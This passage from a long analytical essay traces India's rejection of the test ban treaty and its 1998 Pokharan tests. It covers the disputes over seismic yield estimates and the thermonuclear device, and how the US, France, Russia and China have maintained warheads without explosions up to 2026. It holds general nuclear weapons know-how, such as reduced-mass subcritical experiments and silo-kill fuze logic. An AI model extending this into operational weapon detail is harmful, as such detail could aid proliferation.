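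Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, doubted that India was acting mainly on principle. "Hypocrisy has indeed been the hallmark" of India's nuclear posture, he told the Conference on Disarmament on 20 August. He said India had called its bomb a peaceful explosion and its medium-range missile a "technology demonstrator". Whenever Pakistan proposed a regional agreement, India had answered that it could accept only global ones that also bound the nuclear-weapon states. The test ban was such an agreement, yet India had rejected it. Akram's best point was that India had sponsored the 1993 resolution calling for the treaty without asking for a disarmament timetable. He called the later demand for one "a transparent device" to avoid a commitment.

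Akram had his own interests. Pakistan had insisted on Article XIV, which prevented the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it, so Pakistan could praise the treaty with little risk of being bound by it while India stayed out.

Shah answered similar charges at his press conference on 30 August by pointing to India's 1954 proposal. He said that when the talks began, India had believed the nuclear-weapon states were prepared to take a firm first step towards eliminating their weapons. The 1995 extension gave India some reason to stop believing this.

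India was also inconsistent about what it wanted. On 20 August Ghose said that India had not asked for a specific time-frame but did want a commitment in the binding part of the treaty. Ten days later Shah said that it had asked only for a commitment in the preamble. The nuclear-weapon states could have tested India's sincerity by offering one, but according to Mistry, Britain, France and the United States rejected the stronger preamble that thirteen other non-aligned states proposed on 27 June.

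Mistry adds that India had joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1983, although that treaty favours countries that can afford to send expeditions there. So India was willing to accept an unequal treaty when it had something to gain. Egypt, Iran and Zimbabwe made the same complaint about the test ban, but as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty they had little left to lose by signing. India would have lost its freedom to test, which is probably the main reason it made a different decision.

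### Anger at the clause

Shah told the General Assembly on 9 September that India would have let the treaty go forward if the negotiators had left out Article XIV. India's actions support his claim. It was arranging to stand aside when it withdrew its monitoring stations on 26 June, and the 65-state rule it offered in August would also have let it do so. The clause explains why India, having decided not to sign, also tried to stop everyone else from adopting the treaty, but it cannot explain the refusal of 20 June, because Ramaker had not yet written the final version.

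India hardened its demands in 1995 mainly because of the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It refused to sign the test ban mainly to keep its nuclear option, and it vetoed the text mainly because of the entry-into-force clause. The election and the press campaign made it difficult for any government to reverse course.

### Whether India's motives affect its argument

An argument can be sound even if a state makes it to serve its own ends, because soundness depends only on whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. If a shopkeeper reports a rival for selling spoiled meat just to win the rival's customers, an inspector still has to examine the meat.

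Motives matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something. They also matter for predicting whether a concession would have changed India's decision. If Ledogar was right, a promise of disarmament in the preamble would probably not have been enough. But whether experienced states could improve their weapons without explosions, as India claimed, depended on physics, old test data and what the laboratories went on to do, not on India's word. Ledogar could therefore be right about why India opposed the treaty even if Ghose was right about what it still allowed the laboratories to do.

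## 1998 to 2026: India tests, stops and turns to simulation

The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had promised in 1996 to "exercise the nuclear option", returned to power in March 1998 under Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. On 11 May India exploded three nuclear devices simultaneously under the desert at Pokharan, and two more on 13 May. Pakistan responded with its first tests on 28 and 30 May.

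### The five devices

India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) designed the devices at its main laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC). The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) supplied the detonators and triggers and did much of the field engineering. The table combines the yields in a joint statement by DAE and DRDO (1998) with separate figures for the three smallest devices. The consultant Gaurav Rajen (2003, in *Sub-Critical Nuclear Tests*) quotes those figures from an interview with the head of the DAE.

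| Date | Device | Official yield | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Thermonuclear, with two stages | 43 kilotons | To prove a hydrogen bomb design |
| 11 May | Fission | 12 kilotons | To prove a fission warhead |
| 11 May | Low-yield | 0.2 kilotons | To add data on small designs |
| 13 May | Low-yield | 0.5 kilotons | To improve computer simulation and prepare for subcritical experiments |
| 13 May | Low-yield | 0.3 kilotons | The same |

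A yield of 43 kilotons is small for a hydrogen bomb. The two agencies said the designers kept it low so that the explosion would stay underground and do little damage to nearby villages.

Of the devices India tested in 1998, the thermonuclear one matters most to its argument about the test ban. The 1974 test had given India no data on whether a primary would ignite a secondary. If the 1998 device worked, India gained a measurement it could not have made if it had signed the treaty in 1996. If the secondary failed, India's computer codes were wrong about the process for which they had no test data.

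### Reading a yield from a seismic signal

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant stations measure their size as a magnitude. Seismologists convert magnitude to yield with a formula of the form

magnitude = C₁ + C₂ × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

C₂ is between about 0.75 and 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by only about three quarters of a unit. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.8. C₁ depends on how well the local rock carries the waves, and the best way to find it is to measure an explosion of known yield at the same site.

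Official figures put the total yield for 11 May at about 55 kilotons. The American seismologist Terry Wallace concluded from the records of 22 stations that it was no more than 15, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. Brian Barker and colleagues, writing in Science, estimated 9 to 16 kilotons. They also found evidence of only three devices, not five, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998).

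BARC's scientists replied in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998) that the outsiders had made two mistakes. One was to overlook interference between the waves from the two large devices, whose shafts lay about a kilometre apart on an east-west line. The waves from both reached stations to the north together, but in other directions one set arrived slightly late and partly cancelled the other. Correcting for this raised the average magnitude from the published 5.0 or 5.2 to about 5.4.

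The other alleged mistake was Wallace and Barker's assumption that the rock at Pokharan carried seismic waves about as well as the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American seismologists had once made a similar error about the Soviet site, using a formula from Nevada to estimate yields of 300 to 500 kilotons for explosions that were close to 150. Sikka and colleagues instead fitted the formula to India's 1974 test, which gave a C₁ of 4.05 and a yield of 58 kilotons for 11 May. If C₁ were 0.4 higher, the same signal would give a yield of about 18 kilotons.

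India's estimate of the 1998 yield therefore depends on the yield of the 1974 test, which BARC put at 12 to 13 kilotons. After correction, the two events differed by about half a magnitude unit at stations that recorded both, which makes the 1998 total roughly four and a half times the 1974 yield. If the 1974 bomb had yielded only 6 kilotons, the total for 11 May would fall to about 27 kilotons.

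The BARC team also used surface waves, which they thought less sensitive to the site. The average reading again gave 58 kilotons, which they called a "perfect match". But individual readings ranged from 3.4 to 3.9, which their formula converts to yields of about 30 to 125 kilotons. Even the lowest yield is twice Wallace's maximum, so the surface waves favour India's account but don't confirm its exact figure.

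Seismic readings from far away cannot settle the argument. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapons history, notes that published formulas for estimating yield from these readings give results that differ by more than a factor of four, and that Wallace chose one near the low end. The devices also went off together, so their combined signal does not show how much of the energy came from the hydrogen bomb.

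International stations did not detect the two explosions of 13 May. Indian scientists later published measurements of radioactivity from the site, which Rajen accepts as proof that a chain reaction took place. The failure to detect the explosions was a poor result for the treaty's supporters, although the monitoring network was still under construction.

### From testing to simulation

From the first day, the government presented the tests as a way to stop testing. In its statement of 11 May, published by the Press Information Bureau, it said the explosions had produced a "valuable database" for designing weapons of different yields. It expected them to lead to "a sound computer simulation capability", which subcritical experiments might support. Two days later, the government said in the Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998) that the second round was meant partly to provide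 more data for simulation. By 17 May the two agencies were saying that India had reached the stage of subcritical experiments, "if considered necessary".

India then announced a voluntary moratorium on test explosions and offered to consider accepting some of the CTBT's obligations. Twenty months earlier, it had told the General Assembly that it would never sign, "not now, not later". On 24 September 1998, Prime Minister Vajpayee told the United Nations that India had already accepted the treaty's basic obligation and was willing to make it legally binding (Vajpayee 1998, *Mr.Vajpayee's Statement, 53rd Session, 24th Sept 1998 at UNGA*). He wanted to conclude talks with other governments in time for the treaty to take effect by September 1999, and expected the other states named in Article XIV to join "without conditions".

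Vajpayee also explained why India had refused such a restraint in 1996, saying it "would have eroded our capability and compromised our national security". In Geneva, Ghose had called India's restraint a matter of policy and spoken at length about disarmament. Vajpayee's explanation, that India needed to test before it could safely stop, was shorter and more candid.

This sequence supports the technical part of India's case. India had only one old test and did not think it could develop a modern arsenal through simulation, so it exploded five more devices and only then said it could rely on computers. China had done much the same between 1994 and 1996.

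India had condemned this practice in June 1996, when Ghose complained that states were testing during the negotiations to collect data for their computers. In its announcement of 13 May 1998, India gave almost the same reason for its own tests. India had also wanted to ban subcritical experiments, as Rajen points out, but now reserved the right to conduct them.

India's tests and plans for laboratory work could be consistent with its disarmament demands, since a government can want to outlaw something for everyone and still do it while its rivals do. But that does not explain Vajpayee's September offer to discuss the treaty India had rejected, which still had no deadline for disarmament and no limits on laboratory work. He still called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, but no longer as a condition of joining. The change suggests that India's lack of test data had mattered more in 1996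 than its disarmament demands.

Vajpayee repeated the offer in India's Parliament that winter. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. This took away much of the pressure on India, and India did not sign.

### Santhanam's challenge

Doubts about the hydrogen bomb had been public in India since at least 2000, when P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the country's atomic energy commission, argued that its fusion fuel had burned only partly. On 24 August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led DRDO's part of the tests, told a closed seminar on the CTBT in New Delhi that the thermonuclear device had produced much less than its announced yield, and that India should therefore not rush to sign the treaty. He soon repeated this view to the press. In *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009), Santhanam and Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser, went further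 and said that the second stage had failed.

DRDO had installed instruments in the shafts and up to 2.5 kilometres away. According to Santhanam, its 1998 report found that the hydrogen bomb's yield was well below BARC's prediction. Late that year, the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, called a meeting of the two organisations and the heads of the armed forces. When they could not agree, he took a voice vote on the yield and then announced that the government would stand by R. Chidambaram, the head of the atomic energy department.

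Chidambaram and his successor, Anil Kakodkar, answered the article at a press conference that The Hindu reported in September 2009.

| Evidence | Santhanam | Chidambaram and Kakodkar |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments near the shafts | DRDO's were sound and showed a low yield | DRDO's data had anomalies, and specialists from both sides rejected them |
| Yield of the fission bomb | 25 kilotons | 15 kilotons |
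| Surface damage | The thermonuclear shaft and the frame above it survived, with no crater | The device lay in granite and the fission bomb in a different rock |
| Radioactive manganese and sodium | A fission reactor also produces traces | The amounts were far above traces, as fusion would produce |

The undamaged shaft is Santhanam's most striking evidence, but his arithmetic is less convincing. He reasoned that if a 25-kiloton bomb left a crater 25 metres across, a 50-kiloton bomb should have left one almost 70 metres across. But the width of the zone that an underground explosion breaks up grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield in the same rock and at the same depth would widen it by about a quarter. Chidambaram said he could not understand what scaling law Santhanam had used.

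Santhanam also cited foreign experts in support, but his own figures contradict theirs. He put the yield of the fission bomb alone at 25 kilotons, while Wallace and Barker had estimated at most 16 kilotons for all three devices tested on 11 May. Either DRDO's instruments read too high for the fission bomb or the foreign estimates were too low.

The official reply also has gaps. Fusion neutrons can produce the manganese and sodium isotopes that BARC found, but a boosted primary or a partly burned secondary would also release such neutrons. The isotopes show that some fusion took place, and only their exact quantity could show how much. Chidambaram cited BARC's own three-dimensional simulation of the rock to explain the missing crater. Those calculations may be right, but outsiders could not check them independently.

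Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Santhanam wanted India to keep its right to test, and the officials were defending their own work. The journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2009) recalled that Santhanam had written on the fifth anniversary of the tests that they had largely removed India's "asymmetry" with China, which is hard to reconcile with the hydrogen bomb having failed.

American intelligence analysts had reached Santhanam's conclusion long before he did. *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009), by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, cites a November 1998 report that specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory believed the second stage had not ignited as planned. Lewis also quotes Iyengar's estimate that perhaps less than 10 per cent of the fusion fuel had burned. Chidambaram objected that Iyengar did not know the design. On balance, the evidence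 suggests that the test partly failed, but the data that could prove it remain secret.

### How many tests are enough

In a 1999 interview that Rajen quotes, Chidambaram praised the "absolute fit" between the yields his software had predicted and those BARC had measured. If the fit was real, the code had passed a severe test, because India had never before set off one of the kinds of explosion it predicted. But DRDO's readings did not match the prediction for the thermonuclear device, which was the one India most needed to confirm.

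Of India's six test explosions, three were below a kiloton, two were ordinary fission explosions, and one had two stages. Indian designers therefore have only one result for calibrating a model of the second stage.

Designers can learn a lot from a failed test if their instruments show where the process went wrong, but they need another explosion to find out whether their fix works. Lewis notes that Livermore's first hydrogen bomb failed and that China's second one fizzled. The United States and China kept testing and corrected their designs, while India stopped two days after its only hydrogen bomb test.

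Kakodkar claimed in 2009 that the tests had given India the ability to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons, more than four times the largest yield it had announced. Raising the yield may be fairly straightforward if the second stage worked, since the designers said they had held the yield down on purpose. But the claim looks bold beside the view of some American scientists that even Russia and China would need several more tests to go beyond their proven designs.

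Chidambaram argued that advances in science and computing had made large numbers of tests unnecessary. His argument had some merit, because the JASON scientists had traced many old American failures to incomplete design work and weak computers. Iyengar replied that it was "unscientific" to build a deterrent on one low-yield thermonuclear test, and said in effect that engineers would never treat a missile this way. Santhanam added that eleven years after the tests the armed forces had deployed the fission bomb but not the thermonuclear one.

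The number of tests needed therefore depends on the weapon. India's handful of tests was probably enough for a fission warhead, and even its critics accept that this weapon works. With a hydrogen bomb, a state needs at least one clear success, and preferably several, before it can rely on computer simulation instead of further tests.

Computing power was not India's main limitation. Around 2003, BARC's Anupam supercomputer, built from 84 ordinary Pentium machines, ran at 15 billion operations a second. The American weapons programme had computers at least a thousand times faster, but Anupam was about 1,500 times as fast as the mainframes on which American designers had developed much of their stockpile.

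Subcritical experiments can fill part of the gap. Rajen describes one method in which designers keep the shape of a weapon but reduce the mass of every part to 40 per cent. If the full-size version would reach two critical masses when compressed, the small one reaches only 0.8, too little to sustain a chain reaction. Designers can then check whether the metal reaches the predicted density in time. The method can help India make its fission weapons lighter and more efficient, but it cannot show whether a second stage would ignite.

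### The price of another test

When Rajen weighed India's options in 2003, the United States had only recently begun to lift the sanctions it imposed after the 1998 tests. He thought another test would bring back the sanctions, endanger new military cooperation such as the supply of engines for an Indian fighter aircraft, and provoke Pakistan into testing again. India had little civil nuclear trade to lose, because the main suppliers had largely stopped selling to India after 1974.

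The civil nuclear agreement that India and the United States negotiated between 2005 and 2008 gave India more to lose by testing again. India opened its civilian reactors to international inspection, and in return suppliers could sell it reactors and fuel although it remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mainstream Weekly, an Indian magazine, described continuing the test moratorium as a precondition of the deal. Another test would now put India's fuel supply and foreign reactors at risk, as well as aid and military trade, and the potential loss grew with each nuclear power plant India built with foreign help.

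Indian negotiators softened the penalty for testing. According to The Wire, the United States can demand its equipment back after a test only if it first ensures the "uninterrupted operation" of India's reactors. Article 14.2 also requires both governments to consider whether a "changed security environment" or "similar actions by other States" led to the breach. An unprovoked test would therefore have worse consequences for India than one that followed a test by China or the United States.

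Lewis had opposed the exemption that nuclear suppliers granted India in 2008 because he expected India to need another test to finish its hydrogen bomb. The Indian government denied needing one. According to the Arms Control Association's *India's NSA*, the national security adviser said after Santhanam's statement that testing was unnecessary and it was time for a "full-fledged discussion on the CTBT". India still did not sign the treaty.

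### India's position in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. That November the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 168 to 1 for a resolution urging the CTBT's entry into force. The United States cast the only vote against, and India, Mauritius and Syria abstained (IPS, 2025).

India took a harder line on a separate Japanese resolution about nuclear disarmament, voting against its paragraph on the test ban. India (2025) explained that its views on the treaty were "well known" and that it was keeping its "unilateral and voluntary" moratorium. In the same statement, India rejected a moratorium on producing weapons material as "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", weaknesses its own testing moratorium shares, and asked for a binding treaty instead.

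In October 2026 Manish Tewari, a Congress member of parliament, reaffirmed the testing moratorium on India's behalf in the First Committee, according to Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026). He also offered to make two other Indian policies legally binding: never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states that have none. In 1998 Vajpayee had made the same offer about the moratorium.

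Trump's announcement revived the argument in India over the hydrogen bomb. South Asian Voices (2025) quotes several Indian commentators who want to use an American test as cover for an Indian one. Happymon Jacob wrote that if the United States tests, India "must seize the opportunity" to test its thermonuclear design and end the doubts about it. Manoj Joshi wrote in the Hindustan Times that the arsenal had a "deep flaw" because India claimed a weapon "that failed its only test" (Joshi). The German Marshall Fund's *Just Say No to Nuclear Testing* suggests that India and Pakistan have a stronger technical incentive to test than the older nuclear powers because they stopped testing so early in their programmes.

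These proposals show how far India has voluntarily accepted the freeze it refused to accept by treaty. Its 28 years of restraint have preserved the gap between China's proven hydrogen bombs and India's disputed one. India can test again without breaking a treaty, which matters a good deal to those who doubt the 1998 result.

Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear analyst, considers more tests desirable if circumstances allow but not essential to deterrence. A warhead can destroy much of a city without being a hydrogen bomb, and an opponent would have to be very confident that India's weapons would fail before gambling on it. The *South Asian Voices* article also warns that people in villages near Pokharan, such as Khetolai, still live with the effects of earlier explosions, despite official assurances that no radioactivity escaped. It recommends that India improve its missiles and rely on component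 tests and subcritical experiments.

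## 1996 to 2026: what the other nuclear-armed states did without test explosions

Since Pakistan's last test on 30 May 1998, only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device. Ghose predicted in 1996 that the five nuclear-weapon states would refine their weapons in laboratories, and they have had about thirty years to do so. American opponents of the treaty feared instead that untested warheads would slowly become unreliable, and this fear helped defeat the treaty in the Senate in October 1999.

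### Whether old warheads still work

The National Academy of Sciences took up the senators' doubts in 2002. According to the executive summary of its report, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US National Academy of Sciences Report on CTBT, July 31* (2002), confidence in American warheads had a firmer technical basis than when testing stopped ten years earlier, partly because explosions had never played much part in maintaining old weapons. Most American tests were used to develop new designs. The laboratories carried out at most one "stockpile confidence" test a year, nearly always on a newly built warhead.

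Ten years later, the National Research Council found the laboratories better equipped for this work than the first study had expected. The laboratories had extended the lives of existing warheads without tests, and they now knew enough to consider reusing or replacing nuclear components. But the committee also found that inspections of sample warheads had not supplied enough data on ageing, and that a falling share of the budget reached the technical work.

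How plutonium ages was the biggest unknown. When a plutonium nucleus decays, it throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking thousands of nearby atoms out of place. Over decades, this damage and the trapped helium might change how the metal behaves when explosives squeeze it. To see the effects early, Los Alamos and Livermore added plutonium-238 to samples. It decays about 275 times as fast as the usual plutonium-239, so the samples aged by decades in a few years.

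In 2006 the JASON scientists reviewed the results and concluded that most types of American primary would last at least 100 years before plutonium ageing became a problem, compared with earlier official estimates of 45 to 60 years. Most of the plutonium cores in the arsenal date from 1978 to 1989. In 2019 JASON was more cautious and advised the government to study the ageing further and start making new cores soon.

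The W76 submarine warhead, which entered service in 1978, should now last until the 2040s. If warhead cores had deteriorated quickly, a long test ban would have eroded the leaders' advantage.

NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, and Los Alamos planned to begin another series in early 2026. A physicist quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory calls subcritical experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium". According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*, the laboratories use supercomputers to compare the results with data from nuclear tests before 1992.

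In late 1996 the first large computer built for stewardship passed 10¹² operations a second. In November 2024 Livermore's El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸, about 1.7 million times as many. Detail improves much more slowly than speed, because halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation takes eight times as many cells and about twice as many time steps, or about 16 times as much calculation. A computer 1.7 million times as fast therefore allows cells only about 36 times narrower. Designers can now simulate a whole weapon in three dimensions, but they still need formulas fitted to old tests for processes finer than the cells.

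Progress on fusion took longer. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, opened in 2009 and missed its first target date of 2012 for ignition. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 million joules to a capsule of deuterium and tritium, and the fusion reaction released 3.15 million. It was the first laboratory experiment to get more energy from fusion than the laser put into the target.

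A laser fusion shot in April 2025 released 8.6 million joules, equal to about two kilograms of TNT. The American definition of a hydronuclear experiment limits its nuclear energy release to roughly the same amount. The treaty bans hydronuclear experiments but permits laser fusion.

Designers can now check their models against fuel that ignites. But a laser shot does not reproduce a weapon, because the capsule is tiny and no primary ignites it. The National Academy of Sciences wrote in 2002 that even if the laser and the other big machines met all their goals, they would not enable the laboratories to certify new nuclear designs to the usual standard.

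### Repairs, adaptations and new designs

The table sorts the main American projects since 1996 by how much they changed.

| Kind of change | Weapon | What engineers changed | Nuclear explosive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same warhead, kept reliable | W87 | Strengthened the structure | Same | Finished in 2004 |
| Existing design, new use | B61-11 | Added a hardened case that digs into the ground | From an older B61 bomb | In service since 1997 |
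| Existing design, new use | W76-1 | Fitted a new fuze | Largely the same | Deliveries from 2009 |
| Existing design, new use | W76-2 | Cut the yield from about 100 kilotons to perhaps 5 | W76, probably without a working second stage | In service since 2019 |
| Existing design, new use | B61-13 | Added a guided tail to a high-yield bomb | From an older B61 bomb | First one built in 2025 |
| New design | Reliable Replacement Warhead | Whole warhead | New, but close to a tested device | Cancelled in 2009 |
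| New design | W93 | Whole warhead | To draw on deployed or tested designs | Planned for the 2030s |

The B61-11 is the hardest case to reconcile with John Holum's assurances that stewardship would not produce new types of weapon. In 1996, while he was giving those assurances to the Geneva conference, American engineers were putting an existing nuclear explosive into a hardened steel case. The bomb buries itself a few metres deep before it explodes, which sends much more of the shock into a bunker below. It could therefore replace a nine-megaton bomb that had more than twenty times its yield. The air force began receiving it within months of the treaty's signing. Officials called it a modification, and its nuclear explosive was indeed old, but the bomb could do a job that no American weapon of its yield had done before.

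The first Trump administration wanted a low-yield submarine-launched warhead, the W76-2, to deter a limited Russian nuclear attack. Engineers probably made it by leaving the second stage of a W76 warhead inert. They did not need a test explosion, because the first stage already had to work for the full W76 to explode.

The United States has not put an entirely new nuclear explosive into service since it stopped testing, and even its projects for new warheads have stayed close to earlier designs. The George W. Bush administration wanted the Reliable Replacement Warhead to be safer, easier to make and less sensitive to small faults than the warheads it would replace. The winning design, chosen in 2007, started from a device that Livermore had tested but never deployed. Congress cut off funding that year and asked for a nuclear strategy first. For the W93, a submarine warhead, the government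 has promised that the nuclear parts will come from designs already deployed or tested.

### How a fuze made the W76 three times as effective

The W76-1 shows how much a weapon can improve while its nuclear explosive stays largely the same, as Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol explain in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (2017).

The hardest targets are underground missile silos, some of which can withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys such a silo only if it explodes inside a dome-shaped space above it, about 100 metres in radius at ground level. Half of the American Trident missile's warheads come down within about 100 metres of the aim point, so with the old fuze, which set the height of the explosion in advance, a warhead had roughly an even chance of destroying the silo.

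Many of the warheads that missed had passed through the dome on their way to a point beyond the silo. They would have destroyed the silo if they had exploded a moment earlier. The new fuze calculates when to detonate the warhead in three steps.

1. Before launch, the navy moves the aim point about 100 metres beyond the silo, so that warheads that would have fallen short also tend to cross the dome.
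2. The fuze measures the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres, before the air has slowed it much. A warhead higher than planned will land long, and a lower one will land short.
3. The fuze uses this error to choose a height at which the warhead should be inside the dome, and sets it off there.

Kristensen and colleagues calculate that one of the new warheads has an 86 per cent chance of destroying a silo, up from 50 per cent for an old one. An attacker would have needed three old warheads to reach about the same chance (1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent). Two new ones give 98 per cent (1 − 0.14²) if their errors are independent. In 2017 the United States had 506 of these warheads on submarines and Russia had 136 silos, so an attack with two warheads on every silo would have used 272. All American submarine warheads could threaten such targets by 2017, up from only about a fifth ten years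 earlier.

These estimates come from outsiders and cover only warheads that reach the target area. But the US Department of Energy was open about the fuze's purpose, writing in 1997 that it would let the W76 take advantage of the missile's accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *small fuze big effect* contrasts this with the British government's account, which did not present the fuze as an upgrade.

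The engineers needed missile flights to prove the fuze, but no nuclear explosions. India's wider ban would not have stopped them, because a fuze releases no nuclear energy. The method also does not require a large archive of nuclear tests, so any state with an accurate missile and a warhead it trusts could develop something similar. The fuze therefore supports India's claim that the leaders could improve their weapons without explosions, but not its claim that followers could not.

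### What designers could not do without explosions

The claim about followers is better supported for the nuclear explosive itself. The National Research Council compared what states with different amounts of test experience could achieve at each yield.

| Nuclear yield | A state with little test experience could | An experienced state could also |
|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical) | Study materials and certify a simple, bulky fission weapon | Gain some insight into boosted designs |
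| Below 1 ton | Practise weapons physics | Check safety, validate some unboosted designs and settle some questions about its codes |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Work on better implosion designs | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton and validate some untested designs |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually develop boosted and two-stage weapons | Develop new versions of both, and more exotic weapons |

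Without full-scale tests, the beginner is stuck with a bulky fission weapon, while the experienced state keeps the hydrogen bomb it already has.

North Korea shows what a follower can gain by testing. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, while its sixth and most recent, in September 2017, yielded well over 100 kilotons by most estimates. The government called the 2017 device a hydrogen bomb. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but a yield that large requires at least some fusion or a great deal of fissile material.

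The limits are harder to see for the experienced states. As far as is publicly known, none of them has deployed the weapons on Holum's list of January 1996, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The test ban may not be the only reason. American laboratories studied such advanced concepts while they could still test, and the National Research Council notes that the laboratories did not go on to build weapons mainly because the armed forces never established a need.

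The American government now wants to develop new warheads without test explosions. A Wall Street Journal report of September 2026, reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), says that the Trump administration has reversed Obama-era limits on new warheads and capabilities. A start-up is building a fusion plant in Albuquerque, which should open by the end of the decade, to expose weapon parts to conditions like those in a nuclear blast. This is partly to check that new designs will work. The plant may not be able to show that, because it will test parts and not the sequence in which a primary ignites a secondary.

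### France and Russia

France has deployed new warheads under the ban. Its 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, explained that French factories could not guarantee identical copies of the old warheads without nuclear testing. Designers therefore switched to a "robust" design that tolerates small differences in manufacture. They had validated the concept in the last series of test explosions in the Pacific. The new warheads went into service on aircraft around 2010 and on submarines from 2016.

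Russia remakes its warheads about every ten years, according to the National Academy of Sciences, so it depends less on predicting how they will age. This is expensive, and the academy thought Russian designers would like to develop a longer-lasting type, which would probably require tests above ten kilotons. The ban has therefore limited Russia even in routine maintenance.

Some Russian weapon scientists wanted thousands of battlefield weapons with yields of 10 to 100 tons. The US National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that Russia would have to break the treaty's zero-yield rule to be confident in a new design of this kind. In 2012, a later academy committee thought Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield weapons by adapting old designs. Outsiders cannot tell how far Russia has gone, because it keeps its warhead designs secret.

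Russia's missiles are much easier to observe. Since 1996 Russia has replaced most of its Soviet land-based missiles, built a new class of submarine, and deployed a glider that carries a nuclear warhead at more than five times the speed of sound. It has also flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the treaty does not restrict any of this work.

### China's larger arsenal

Arsenals still grew or shrank under the ban. The figures below include warheads in service or in reserve. The Russian and Chinese figures are estimates by outside analysts, and the higher Russian figure for 1996 also seems to include retired warheads.

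| State | Warheads in 1996 | Warheads in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 12,000 to 24,000 | 4,300 |
| China | 230 to 400 | 600 |

In 1996 the United States had between 28 and 48 times as many warheads as China, and by 2025 it had about six times as many. China's long-range missile force has grown even faster. The National Academy of Sciences reported about 20 missiles in 2002, American officials counted 50 to 75 around 2010, and the Pentagon estimated about 400 in 2024. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new silos under construction in the Chinese desert.

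This does not necessarily contradict Sun and Kulacki's view that the ban held China back most, because a state can build as many copies of a tested warhead as it has plutonium and money for. In 2002 the academy predicted that China could greatly expand its force, and put several warheads on one missile, using types it had already tested. It added that making a warhead smaller depends at least as much on its batteries, fuze and other non-nuclear parts as on the nuclear explosive.

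With more tests, China might have developed lighter warheads that needed less plutonium, so that each missile could carry more of them. The academy expected China to gain more from further testing than the United States would. The ban therefore probably restricted Chinese designs more than American ones, but it did not prevent the build-up.

China could expand in this way because it had finished testing a light hydrogen bomb before it signed. India had not finished such tests, and the academy found that it could make "essentially no progress" towards stockpiling these weapons while respecting a test ban.

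### The treaty's status and the accusations of 2026

The treaty is still not in force, although 188 states had signed it by September 2026 and 178 had ratified it by early 2024. It lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states whose ratification Article XIV requires. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position and would not test unless the United States did.

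Russia remains a signatory, and international law forbids signatories from defeating a treaty's purpose even before it takes effect. In the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of campaign organisations recalls that all five nuclear-weapon states agreed in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's purpose. But until the treaty enters into force, nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

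At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear explosives. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not settle the question. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then told Nevadans they need not worry about a "mushroom cloud".

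In December 2025 it was still unclear what policy, if any, had changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The Arms Control Association reported that by September 2026 the US government had taken no active steps towards a nuclear explosion that year, though the association's director believed the White House was still exploring the idea.

Trump justified the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In early 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data from that day inconclusive. A small signal could come from an earthquake, ordinary explosives or a nuclear device, and a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966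 a 380-ton American test in a salt cavern produced a signal like that of a 5-ton blast.

On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) links the experiment to the charge against China.

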